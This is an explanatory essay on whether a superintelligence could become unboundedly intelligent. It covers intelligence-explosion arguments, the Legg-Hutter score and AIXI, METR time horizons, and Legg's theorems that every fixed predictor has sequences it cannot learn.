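# Whether a Superintelligence Could Become Unlimitedly Intelligent: Limits from Architecture, Physics and the World

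## What a limit on intelligence would mean

A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms humans, including large groups of experts, on virtually all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives a rough scale on which a superintelligence would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. Researchers disagree about how far beyond that level an AI could go. Some expect machine intelligence to level off not far above the best humans, others expect it to rise until it reaches physical limits, and a few write as though it could keep rising forever.

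The idea of machines that keep improving machines goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, suggested that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (usually dated to 1965 by later writers), argued for this. If a machine could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever, it could also design better machines than humans can, because designing machines is one of those activities. An "intelligence explosion" would then begin, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

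As Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Good only implied that the process would repeat, with a first AI building a second, the second building a third, and so on. This process is now called recursive self-improvement. Good did not write that it would go on for ever, and whether it has an end is a separate question.

### The argument in steps

As an argument about limits, the idea runs like this:

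1. Every mind has an architecture: a fixed design that settles what it computes with, how its parts connect, and which of them learning can change.
2. An architecture bounds what its mind can do.
3. An AI that rewrites its own architecture might escape the bound, and the AI that results might escape the next one.
4. So the intelligence of such an AI might have no limit.

Hardly anyone disputes that every mind has an architecture. A dualist might, if they think that nonphysical processes carry out some of the brain's functions. Chalmers, a philosopher with some sympathy for dualism, sees little evidence for a version strong enough to matter here (*The Singularity*, 2010).

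AI researchers disagree about whether an architecture limits the mind that runs on it. Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued about this publicly in December 2025, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said that human intelligence seems general but is highly specialised. He said humans are bad at chess, for example, because brains lack the speed and memory to search the tree of possible moves. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, which can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

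Hassabis was appealing to the idea of a universal computer, a machine that can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. A laptop can play the games of a 1980s console by imitating the console's chip step by step. With enough extra memory, the console could also run the laptop's programs, though very slowly.

The physicist David Deutsch argues from universality that if other minds exceed ours only in speed and memory, we can make up the difference with computers, as people have long done with pencil and paper. Readers in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum discussion that quotes his argument, objected that a truly universal machine needs infinite memory, which no brain or computer has, and that nobody can wipe a brain and load a new program into it.

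The two sides seem to be talking about different machines. Any two universal computers can run the same programs if they have unlimited time and memory, but a real machine has limited amounts of both, so its design greatly affects how much it can do. Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explained the finite case in a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, transcribed in *Is (Artificial) Intelligence Unbounded?*. There are only finitely many ways to use 10⁴⁰ operations (a 1 followed by forty zeros), so for any particular notion of "best", one of them is best. A redesign can bring a mind closer to that best program, but the mind needs more operations to surpass it.

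Chalmers lists several ways in which redesign might fail to escape a limit on intelligence. Humans might already be near the highest possible intelligence. They might be far below it but still unable to build anything smarter than themselves. Or they might succeed, but with each generation of machines gaining less than the one before. Chalmers considers shrinking gains the most serious of these obstacles, though on balance he expects the process to go far beyond human ability.

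Intelligence could also have a limit even if every machine built a more intelligent successor, because the gains could shrink. In Chalmers's illustration, one generation is 10 percent more intelligent than its maker, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on, and no machine ever gets more than about 21 percent above the starting point. So even if every architecture has a bound and a redesign can always escape it, it does not follow that intelligence has no limit. That conclusion also requires that the gains do not shrink too fast and that no bound applies to all architectures.

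### Speed, knowledge and power

Some of the disagreement about limits comes from confusing intelligence with properties that usually accompany it. Speed is the easiest to mistake for it. Chalmers stipulates that having the same thoughts faster does not make a machine more intelligent. A copy of a human brain running a thousand times faster would do a year's thinking in about nine hours, but the thinking would be the same. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff argued in 1985 that fast computers could design faster ones at an ever-increasing pace. Chalmers notes that such a "speed explosion" could happen without an intelligence explosion, and vice versa. Ord makes a similar distinction about recent economic models of self-improvement. Many of them track how cheaply an AI can do research at a human level, so the growth they describe adds workers without making them more intelligent.

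Speed and intelligence are hard to separate in practice. Speed improves performance on any task with a deadline, and LeCun's complaint about human chess is largely about speed and memory. A definition of superintelligence based on task performance will therefore include some of what Chalmers leaves out.

Knowledge is separate from intelligence because reasoning alone does not supply all of it. Ord writes that even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to find things out. Power over the world is also separate from intelligence. An AI with a perfect design for a bridge still needs steel, workers or robots, and some months to build it. Genewein and colleagues say that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, since measurements have finite precision and moving matter takes time and energy. A limit on what a superintelligence could know or do is therefore not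 automatically a limit on how intelligent it could be.

### Four different claims

People who argue about whether intelligence has a limit may be defending any of four claims: that intelligence can be infinite; that it is always finite but has no highest level; that its highest level is far above humans; or that its highest level is near humans. The second claim can be true even if the first is false, just as every whole number is finite but there is no largest one.

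Few people, if any, argue that intelligence could become literally infinite. In some mathematical models of self-improvement, a quantity reaches infinity on a finite date, but Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this will happen, and Chalmers thinks that finite energy alone would rule it out. Ord also warns that an infinite score need not mean infinite intelligence. Suppose we score a system by the average number of tasks it completes between failures. The score is about 100 at 99 percent reliability, about 1,000 at 99.9 percent, and infinite at 100 percent, but the infinite score means only that the system has stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind. The "time horizon" published by the evaluator METR is similar. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the sort of task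 in METR's benchmark, and other systems might still be far more capable.

The claim that intelligence is finite but has no highest level is harder to settle, because it depends on what one assumes. Christiano thinks there is probably no upper bound if programs can be arbitrarily long and use arbitrary amounts of computation. But for an agent with a given goal, some way of behaving is optimal, and in that sense there is a bound. No physical machine could reach it, because computing the optimal behaviour would, Christiano guesses, involve simulating every universe the agent might be in. And if any machine in the universe can perform only a finite number of operations, the counting argument about 10⁴⁰ operations applies to the universe as a whole, and some way of using all the available operations is best.

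The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence has a maximum by definition. It scores an agent by its expected success averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more. An idealised agent called AIXI, which no computer can run exactly, attains the maximum. An environment is simpler if it has lower Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have very low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. A million digits from tossing a fair coin almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, since no program does much better than listing them. The first million binary digits of pi look as disorderly as the coin tosses, but their complexity is low because a short program generates them. An object's complexity depends slightly on which universal computer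 runs the program, but the difference between two computers is at most the length of an interpreter that translates between them.

Most of the practical disagreement is about whether the highest possible level of intelligence is far above humans or near them. Chalmers argues that it is far above, because it would be surprising if evolution had reached the upper bound just recently. Genewein and colleagues also think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if large collectives of AIs count, though they say nobody can reliably forecast where the ceiling is. Evolution's short search is a reasonable argument against the limit happening to be near human level, but it gives no estimate of how high the limit is. Deutsch's view is one version of the claim that the limit is near humans. He holds that humans are already at the highest level in what a mind can understand, however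 much faster machines become. A weaker version is that higher levels exist but no easy path leads to them from systems like us. Chalmers doubts this, because a designer can try a quite different design instead of improving an old one by small steps.

"Near" and "far" also depend on the scale. In chess's Elo ratings, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points a decade, its rating rises at a steady rate, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow about tenfold each decade. Ord uses chess to show that the same progress can be linear on one natural scale and exponential on another. This kind of rescaling can make a given gap look small or enormous, but it cannot turn unbounded growth into bounded growth.

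### Where progress could stop

A ceiling is a level of intelligence that a given kind of system cannot exceed, whatever the reason. Ord distinguishes six, and a plain case helps with each:

- Limits of intelligence itself. A perfect reasoner who plays noughts and crosses against a careful child gets a draw, because the game allows nothing better.
- Limits of intelligence per unit of resource. A mind with ideal hardware and software that draws on one star has only that star's energy to think with. The galaxy has about 200 billion stars, but spreading to them is slow.
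- Limits of the hardware paradigm. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, much as the best possible vacuum-tube computer would fall short of a phone.
- Limits of the algorithmic paradigm. The best possible neural network may do worse than some other kind of program on the same hardware. Someone who multiplies by repeated addition can practise for years and still lose to someone who knows long multiplication.
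- Limits of training data. Much skill never gets written down. An AI that has read every book on violin-making may still not know how the wood should feel under the plane.
- Earlier stalls. An AI might keep rewriting its scaffold, the software around a model that hands it tools and instructions. Ord expects some gains from this, but thinks them very unlikely to go far while the model itself stays the same.

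The list runs roughly from the highest and firmest ceilings to the lowest and softest. Self-redesign would most directly affect the ceiling set by the algorithmic paradigm. New kinds of chip could raise the hardware ceiling, and experiments could supply missing data. An AI could not change the rules of noughts and crosses by changing itself. Ord complains that discussions of self-improvement sometimes assume it would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then treat the resulting system as omniscient or perfectly rational. If self-improvement stopped at one of the lower ceilings, the system could be much weaker than that, and two AIs with different starting designs might stop at different levels.

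Researchers usually measure the height of a ceiling on intelligence by the resources needed to reach it, counted in orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so going from 10 to 1,000 is two. The usual resource is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a company doubles its stock of chips and also finds a training method that needs a third as many calculations, its effective compute grows sixfold. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year better hardware multiplies effective compute by 1.5, rising investment by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3, though they stress that each factor is uncertain. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten, or one order of magnitude a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, so for every copy of an AI that can run today, more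 copies could run than there are people on Earth.

Effective compute is only an input to capability. Genewein and colleagues allow that capabilities might grow in proportion to it, or that each equal gain might require multiplying it by ten. In the second case, ten billion times the effective compute would produce ten such gains.

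## The highest possible score in a formal theory of intelligence

Effective compute measures what goes into a mind. Measuring the ability that comes out requires a definition of intelligence, and the best-known definition with a provable maximum is the Legg-Hutter score. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter started from some 70 informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, as Legg and Veness (2011) recount in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and condensed them into one: intelligence is how well an agent can reach its goals across many different kinds of environment. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, then turned that phrase into a formula:

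Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent. Any rule that takes in everything that has happened so far and produces the next action will do, including a human pressing keys.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a maze or a card game. In each round it takes the agent's action and returns an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
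- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so 2^(−K(μ)) is its weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

The weights reflect Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. Legg and Hutter give a fourth-degree polynomial that also fits the four numbers but continues with 58. An intelligent guesser still chooses the simpler rule, and the weights give higher scores to agents that do the same.

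Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in each environment at 1 and allow rewards to be spread over time in any way within that cap. This replaces the usual method of weighting the future, which discounts later rewards by a fixed percentage per round. An agent that discounts by 5 percent a round hardly plans beyond 20 rounds, and some tasks need longer plans.

### Why the score has a maximum

Suppose only three environments exist, each lasting two rounds. In each round, the agent presses a left or right button, and a correct press earns half a point. In environment A, with weight 1/2, left is correct both times. In B, with weight 1/4, right is correct both times. In C, with weight 1/8, right is correct first and then left. The agent does not know which environment it is in.

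| Strategy | Reward in A | Reward in B | Reward in C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left first, then repeat if it paid and switch if not | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 10/16 |
| Right first, then repeat if it paid and switch if not | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 9/16 |
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 9/16 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 5/16 |
| Knowing the environment in advance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 14/16 |

The weights add up to 14/16 and no agent can earn more than 1 in any environment, so no score can exceed 14/16. The highest score an agent can achieve is 10/16, because it has to press a button before it has learned anything, and more thinking would not change that. The best strategy earns nothing in environment C, where a zero lowers the total score least because C has the smallest weight.

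The full set E is infinite, but its weights add up to at most 1. The weight of an environment is the chance that a run of coin tosses would spell out its shortest program. Legg and Hutter use a computer on which no valid program is the beginning of another, so these outcomes are mutually exclusive and their chances cannot add up to more than 1. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that even a perfect agent scores less than 1, because one of the environments gives no reward whatever the agent does. Another always gives full reward, so no agent scores 0.

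The score ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one environment among infinitely many. A crude learner scores higher by keeping a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation. A learner that remembers two rounds instead of one does better, and one that also plans two rounds ahead does better still.

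*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) includes the criticism that the simplest problems get a very high weight. An environment that takes 100 more bits to describe gets about 10³⁰ times less weight. If the feats that would distinguish a superintelligence take long programs to describe, they hardly affect the score. The criticism is weaker than it seems, because a short program can pose a hard problem. A few lines of code can encrypt a message and reward only the decrypted text, and if the key is large enough, the known methods of cracking it on ordinary computers take far too long.

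### AIXI

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes AIXI, the agent that attains the maximum. In each round it does the following:

1. Take every program that could be generating the environment, and discard those that would have produced anything different from what AIXI has seen so far.
2. Give each remaining program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits.
3. For every possible plan, including what to do after each possible observation, work out the total reward it would earn in each remaining program. Multiply each total by the program's weight and add up the results.
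4. Carry out the first action of the plan with the highest sum. Then take in the new observation and reward, and start again.

In the example with environments A, B and C, AIXI would press left first. If that produced a reward, only A would remain possible and AIXI would press left again. If not, B and C would remain, and AIXI would press right because B has twice the weight of C.

AIXI gets the highest score almost by definition. An agent's score is its average reward over all environments under these weights, and AIXI always follows the plan with the highest average. Legg and Hutter derived their score from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI, so its top score is not independent evidence that AIXI is the right ideal.

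An agent with the best possible average score can still do very badly in particular environments. Hutter imagines two environments in which one first action leads to full reward forever ("heaven") and another leads to none forever ("hell"). The action that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other, so no agent can do well in both. In another of his examples, only one of a huge number of outputs is correct and nothing hints at which, so in the worst case even AIXI has to try nearly all of them.

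No computer can run AIXI, because its first step, discarding programs, requires knowing what each program would output. Some programs run forever without producing anything, and no general method can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow. Even without that problem, planning would take too much computation. With two possible actions and two possible observations per round, looking 50 rounds ahead means considering 4⁵⁰ futures, or about 10³⁰.

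Leike and Hutter, who discount future rewards instead of capping them, prove that computable agents can still get as close to the maximum as one likes. An agent could store a table of what AIXI would do in the first thousand or million rounds and act arbitrarily afterwards, when little reward is left to lose. The proof shows that such a table exists, but not how to fill it in. Since no computable agent reaches the maximum, there is no best computable agent by this measure. Another can always do slightly better, but the possible gains shrink towards zero as agents approach the maximum.

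### A version that a computer could run

Hutter also designed AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It searches for the best agent whose program is at most l bits long and runs for at most t steps per round.

Each candidate program must output an action and an estimate of the future reward it will earn. An inflated estimate could get a program's action chosen, so AIXItl accepts only programs with a mathematical proof that they never overestimate. It finds these proofs by generating every string of bits up to some length and checking which ones are valid proofs. After this setup, it runs all the accepted programs in every round, stops each after t steps, and carries out the action with the highest estimate.

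Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well as any other program within the limits when programs are compared by the reward they can be proved to earn. The comparison excludes good programs whose reward estimates are too hard to prove.

Each round takes roughly 2^l · t steps, and Hutter calls the factor of 2^l unreasonably large. For programs of 100 bits, this is about 10³⁰ times the work of running one program. A one-kilobyte program, tiny by modern standards, has about 8,000 bits, and 2^8,000 has more than 2,400 digits. The setup takes even longer, because the proofs are usually much longer than the programs.

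We can therefore learn little from AIXItl about how intelligent a real machine could be. If a program of length l outperforms humans and can prove its estimates, AIXItl will match it, but Hutter's theorem does not establish whether such a program exists or how good the best one is. Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for each equal gain in intelligence, though they also mention more sophisticated approximations.

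### Games with a perfect strategy

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) considers whether a maximum level of intelligence would rule out an intelligence explosion. It starts with worlds that consist of a single game. In a world of nothing but tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses), perfect strategies exist and are easy to learn. Once a player has learned one, nothing can play more intelligently, and a computer a million times faster would only play the same moves sooner.

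Chess also has a perfect strategy, searching every line of play to the end of the game, but it takes too much computation for anyone to carry out. Hutter says the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect Go player, and that it is easy to invent a game that no computer the universe could hold would play perfectly. In a chess world, intelligence therefore has a theoretical limit, but in practice players keep improving without reaching it, as chess programs have done since they overtook the best humans.

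Hutter thinks intelligence may have no upper limit in the real world, which is far richer than chess. He also thinks the real world may be like chess, with AIXI as the perfect player that others can approach but never equal. He does not claim to know which is right.

The difference between the two games matters more for forecasting than the fact that both have a perfect strategy, because a forecaster who knows only that a perfect strategy exists cannot tell whether players will soon reach it or still be improving in a million years.

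### Turning a bounded score into an infinite one

Hutter then shows how easily a bounded rise can look like an explosion. Let perfect chess have an intelligence of I = 1, and suppose that the best program reaches I = 0.9 at time 0.9, I = 0.99 at time 0.99, and so on. Progress is steady and ends at time 1. Now measure the same programs by 1/(1 − I):

| I | 1/(1 − I) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
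| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 | infinite |

On the stretched scale, intelligence reaches infinity at time 1, even though every program still plays the same moves. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, because a program at 0.501 seems only slightly better than one at 0.5. But he sees a case for the stretched scale. In a society of agents that are all close to AIXI, a tiny advantage might decide who survives or holds power, much as a fraction of a second decides a race. He admits that this is a weak analogy.

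Ord's example of a measure that can harmlessly become infinite is the average number of tasks a system completes per failure, which uses this formula with reliability in place of I. He compares it to a distinction between two breakdowns in the mathematics of Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole. The breakdown at the hole's outer edge comes only from the choice of coordinates, which physicists took decades to establish, while the one at the centre remains in any coordinates. Ord calls an infinity of the first kind a coordinate singularity, and he counts an infinite time between failures as one because it means only that reliability has reached 100 percent.

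The formula 1/(1 − I) stretches a finite range into an infinite one, unlike the logarithm behind chess ratings. A report that some measure is heading for infinity therefore means little unless we know what is being measured.

METR's time horizon is a practical case. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and records how often an AI succeeds at each. It then fits a curve of success against task length, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, as Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph*. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Claude Mythos Preview later reached roughly 16 hours, at the upper edge of what METR could then measure, as Faster, Please! reported in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure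 they trust it*. Most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, so METR needed longer ones. Its latest figure, from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), is up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks. METR found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

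Suppose that an AI runs the same risk of failure in every hour of a task. A 27-hour horizon then corresponds to a 2.5 percent risk per hour. Ten more doublings would take three years at the current pace and would bring the horizon to about 27,600 hours, or some 14 years of full-time work. The chance of getting through an hour without failing would rise from 97.5 to 99.9975 percent. These are two measures of the same improvement. If the risk fell to zero, the horizon would be infinite.

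Real failures are less regular than a constant risk per hour would imply. METR measured a horizon of 27 minutes at 80 percent success for Opus 4.5, whereas a constant risk would have given about an hour and a half. A 50 percent horizon could become infinite even without perfect reliability, if the AI succeeded 60 percent of the time however long the task was.

Critics also doubt that the horizon measures general ability. Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic because a computer can score them automatically, they involve no other agents, and mistakes seldom carry a penalty. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that AIs manage much shorter tasks in those companies' real work. Neither objection casts doubt on the fast progress METR finds on its own tasks, but both support Ord's warning that a system with an infinite horizon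 might still lack creativity, or be unable to learn from few examples or keep learning on the job.

### The choice of universal computer

The most serious objection to the Legg-Hutter score, raised by Hutter himself with Jan Leike, is that the score can depend heavily on which universal computer runs the programs. Changing the computer changes an environment's complexity by at most the length of an interpreter. But complexity is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of 100 bits, which hardly matters for an object with a complexity of a million bits, can change an environment's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

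In the toy case, suppose that another computer has a shorter description for B than for A, so that A has weight 1/4 and B has weight 1/2. The strategy that starts with left now scores 8/16, and the one that starts with right scores 11/16. Their ranking has reversed, although the agents and environments are the same.

In an extreme case, Leike and Hutter pick any computable way of behaving, however foolish, and construct a universal computer that gives a very high weight to one particular environment. That environment seems normal as long as the agent behaves in the chosen way, but gives no reward ever again after the first deviation. An AIXI that takes its weights from this computer will conform as long as it expects any reasonable reward from doing so. Because it never deviates, it never learns that deviating would not have ended its rewards. If the chosen behaviour predicts every third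 bit of a sequence correctly and gets the rest wrong, this AIXI will be right a third of the time, which is worse than an agent that guesses by tossing a coin.

Such an AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score when it is scored with the weights of an ordinary computer. Changing the computer used for scoring, rather than AIXI, can have the same result. Any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the highest possible score if the universal computer used for scoring is chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is subjective and that AIXI is a "relative theory", though they allow that it may still serve as a gold standard.

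Legg and Hutter had already noted in 2007 that changing the computer can reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the computers were simple. Requiring simple computers would rule out the rigged ones, but nobody can say which computers are simple or natural. Leike and Hutter report that one attempt to define this mathematically failed. Requiring a short interpreter between the chosen computer and a standard one leaves the same problem, because someone has to choose the standard.

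Another reply is to change the agent. AIXI can keep its initial biases forever because it explores too little. Tor Lattimore designed a variant that explores more, and its average performance approaches the best possible whichever universal computer is chosen. But the variant has to try actions that it predicts will be extremely harmful or dangerous, and it can satisfy the mathematical guarantee by falling into a trap where its actions make no difference.

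Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, write that researchers often consider the choice of computer irrelevant in the limit, though it may matter in practice. They suggest addressing this by collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a predictor on it. This seems sensible for building AI, but it replaces a universal measure of intelligence with one fitted to the world we live in.

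Whichever universal computer one chooses, the highest possible score is still below 1, and the AIXI that uses the same computer attains it. The choice affects how the other agents rank and how far below the maximum they score.

### Where humans might stand

Legg and Hutter's cap of 1 on total reward is a convention. If they had chosen 1,000, every score would be a thousand times higher, but the agents would be the same. The maximum shows that average success across all environments cannot rise for ever, but it does not show how much higher than humans an agent could score.

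Finding that out would require a human's score, which nobody can calculate because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. Legg and Veness call the measure a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it by testing agents in many randomly generated environments, but they decline to guess how people would do. Humans should do well in very simple environments. In complex ones they might do no better than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain specialises in processing input from the senses.

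Hutter's 2012 paper leaves open how far humans are below AIXI. They may be so far below it that people watching machines improve would see what amounted to an explosion, even though intelligence has a limit. Or humans may already be near the limit, so that machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than us but not incomprehensibly so. Hutter cannot rule out the second possibility, but he doubts it because humans are more intelligent than dogs, dogs are more intelligent than worms, and he knows of no good argument that the series should end close to us.

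Even an exact human score might not show how far humans are below AIXI. Leike and Hutter construct a universal computer on which every agent that always acts the same way in the same situation scores either below 0.001 or above 0.999, depending only on its first action. On that scale, a human who happened to choose the right first action would score within 0.001 of AIXI, while one who chose wrongly would score near the lowest possible value.

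The score also doesn't depend on how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter chose this deliberately, arguing that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. An agent could therefore take a billion years over each move without lowering its score, because the environment doesn't change until the agent acts. A real machine has deadlines and limited energy, so its highest achievable score may be far below AIXI's.

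## Why every fixed program has tasks it cannot learn

The program an agent runs limits what it can learn, even if the agent has a billion years for every move. LeCun made a mild version of this claim when he complained that human brains lack the speed and memory to play chess well, since more of both would help. A much stronger version is that every learning program, however much time, memory and data it gets, fails completely at some task that another program of about the same size does perfectly.

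Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that every fixed program has tasks it cannot learn, even when the only tasks are predicting sequences of 0s and 1s. The program, called a predictor, sees one bit at a time and guesses the next. It has unlimited time, storage and data, and it counts as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, even if that takes a trillion bits and nobody can tell which mistake was the last. Legg considered only sequences that some program can print, because a predictor can't be faulted for failing to predict coin tosses. The results also apply to agents that act, because an agent has to predict what its actions will lead to.

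### How to defeat a predictor

Take any predictor p and build a sequence as follows:

1. Run p before it has seen anything, and make the first bit the opposite of its guess.
2. Run p on that first bit, and make the second bit the opposite of its new guess.
3. Carry on for ever, each time running p on all the bits so far and writing down the opposite of what it guesses.

In symbols, each new bit is 1 − p(all earlier bits). The predictor is wrong every time, so it never learns the sequence. Yet a program can print the sequence, because the three steps are such a program.

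Suppose that p guesses whichever bit has come up more often so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie:

| Bits so far | More common bit | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | tie | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | tie | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | tie | 0 | 1 |

The simple alternating sequence 101010… defeats this predictor. Another predictor, which guesses 0 for the first two bits and then always guesses the bit from two places back, makes only one mistake on that sequence. But 11001100… defeats the second predictor.

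Combining predictors does not remove this limit. Suppose a program runs a million predictors and always follows the one that has made the fewest mistakes so far. It is still a single program, so some sequence makes it wrong every time. Each time, the predictor with the fewest mistakes makes another, so all of them keep making mistakes and none ever learns the sequence. A program that can rewrite itself has the same limit, because its rules for rewriting are part of the program it started as.

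A predictor can also make its guesses partly at random. For each bit, Legg estimates whether the predictor is more likely to guess 0 or 1, then writes down the less likely value. The predictor is then right about half the time at best, no better than pure guessing.

### Learning more takes a more complex program

The sequence that defeats a predictor is hardly more complex than the predictor itself. A program can print the sequence by running the predictor and flipping each guess. If the code added to the predictor takes c bits, the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity is at most the predictor's plus c, so every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence.

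Legg's main theorem follows from the defeating sequence. If a predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits, its defeating sequence must have a complexity above n, because the predictor cannot learn it. That sequence's complexity is at most c bits more than the predictor's, so the predictor's complexity must be more than n − c bits. If c is 100 bits, for example, a predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must itself have a complexity of more than 999,900 bits.

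AIXI takes only four steps to describe, but no computer can run it. Legg's theorem shows that no program a computer can run is both as short and as general as AIXI, even with unlimited time and data.

The theorem concerns learning *every* sequence up to some complexity, but a predictor can learn particular sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a short program that looks for repeating blocks will eventually learn a sequence that repeats the same million random bits forever.

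Legg also showed that a predictor of only slightly more than n bits is enough. It stores a number, h, which is how many programs of up to n bits print forever. To predict the next bit, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed far enough to include that bit. It then picks one whose output matches every bit seen so far and predicts that program's next bit. Early on, it may pick a program that later stops printing. After enough bits, only the h programs that print forever remain as candidates, and any that still match will keep matching.

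Although h exists and takes only about n bits to write down, no short program can calculate it from n. If one could, the whole predictor would be short, which the theorem rules out.

### The halting problem and Gödel's theorem

The difficulty with h is a form of the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve this problem in every case. His proof uses the same flip as Legg's lemma.

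Suppose a program H could always determine whether a given program would stop on a given input. Then we could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. D runs for ever if H predicts that the program would stop, and stops otherwise. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts D will do. H is wrong about D, so no such H exists.

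A few lines of code can test the even numbers from 4 upwards in order and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. If H existed, it could determine whether that program ever stops, and so settle Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742.

Kurt Gödel had proved a related limit on mathematics in 1931. For any system of axioms that covers ordinary arithmetic, never proves a falsehood, and has proofs a computer can check, there is a true statement with no proof in that system. This follows from the halting problem. If every program that runs forever could be proved to do so from the axioms, we could decide whether any program stops by running it while generating every possible proof, one after another. Eventually, either the program would stop or a proof that it never stops would appear. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so some programs must run forever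 without the axioms being able to prove it.

Legg combined this kind of argument with the theorem about complexity. Very powerful predictors exist, but beyond a certain level of power no proof can establish that any particular program is one of them. Suppose we want a predictor that provably learns every sequence of up to a million bits:

1. Write a search program that generates all possible proofs and stops at the first one showing that some predictor has this power. It then prints that predictor.
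2. The search program is short. Let the part that generates and checks proofs take 1,000 bits. Writing the number one million takes about 20 more.
3. If the search succeeded, the predictor it printed would have a complexity of at most about 1,020 bits, because a program of that length had produced it.
4. But a predictor with this power needs a complexity of about a million bits. So the search never succeeds, and there is no such proof to find.

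Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of axioms and computer, proofs stop being possible when n reaches about 1,000. People can still build a more powerful predictor and watch it succeed, but they cannot have a mathematical guarantee that it will. Legg concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. AI companies already work this way, training a model and then testing it to find out what it can do.

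### Whether the world contains unlearnable tasks

These theorems are about as firm as any limit can be, but they are easy to overinterpret. A defeating sequence is built by running one particular program and contradicting its prediction at every step. The weather and the shape of a protein do not depend on what a program predicts, so the theorems do not show that a program must fail to learn them.

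Another of Legg's results suggests that unlearnable sequences are even less likely to arise in practice. A single short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce, even if some early bits take longer. It runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, finds the first whose output matches the sequence so far, and predicts that program's next bit. A sequence therefore requires a complex predictor only if, however far it runs, there are later bits that take at least 2ⁿ steps. At the 300th bit, 2ⁿ is about 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so it is hard to see how any natural process could produce much of such a sequence.

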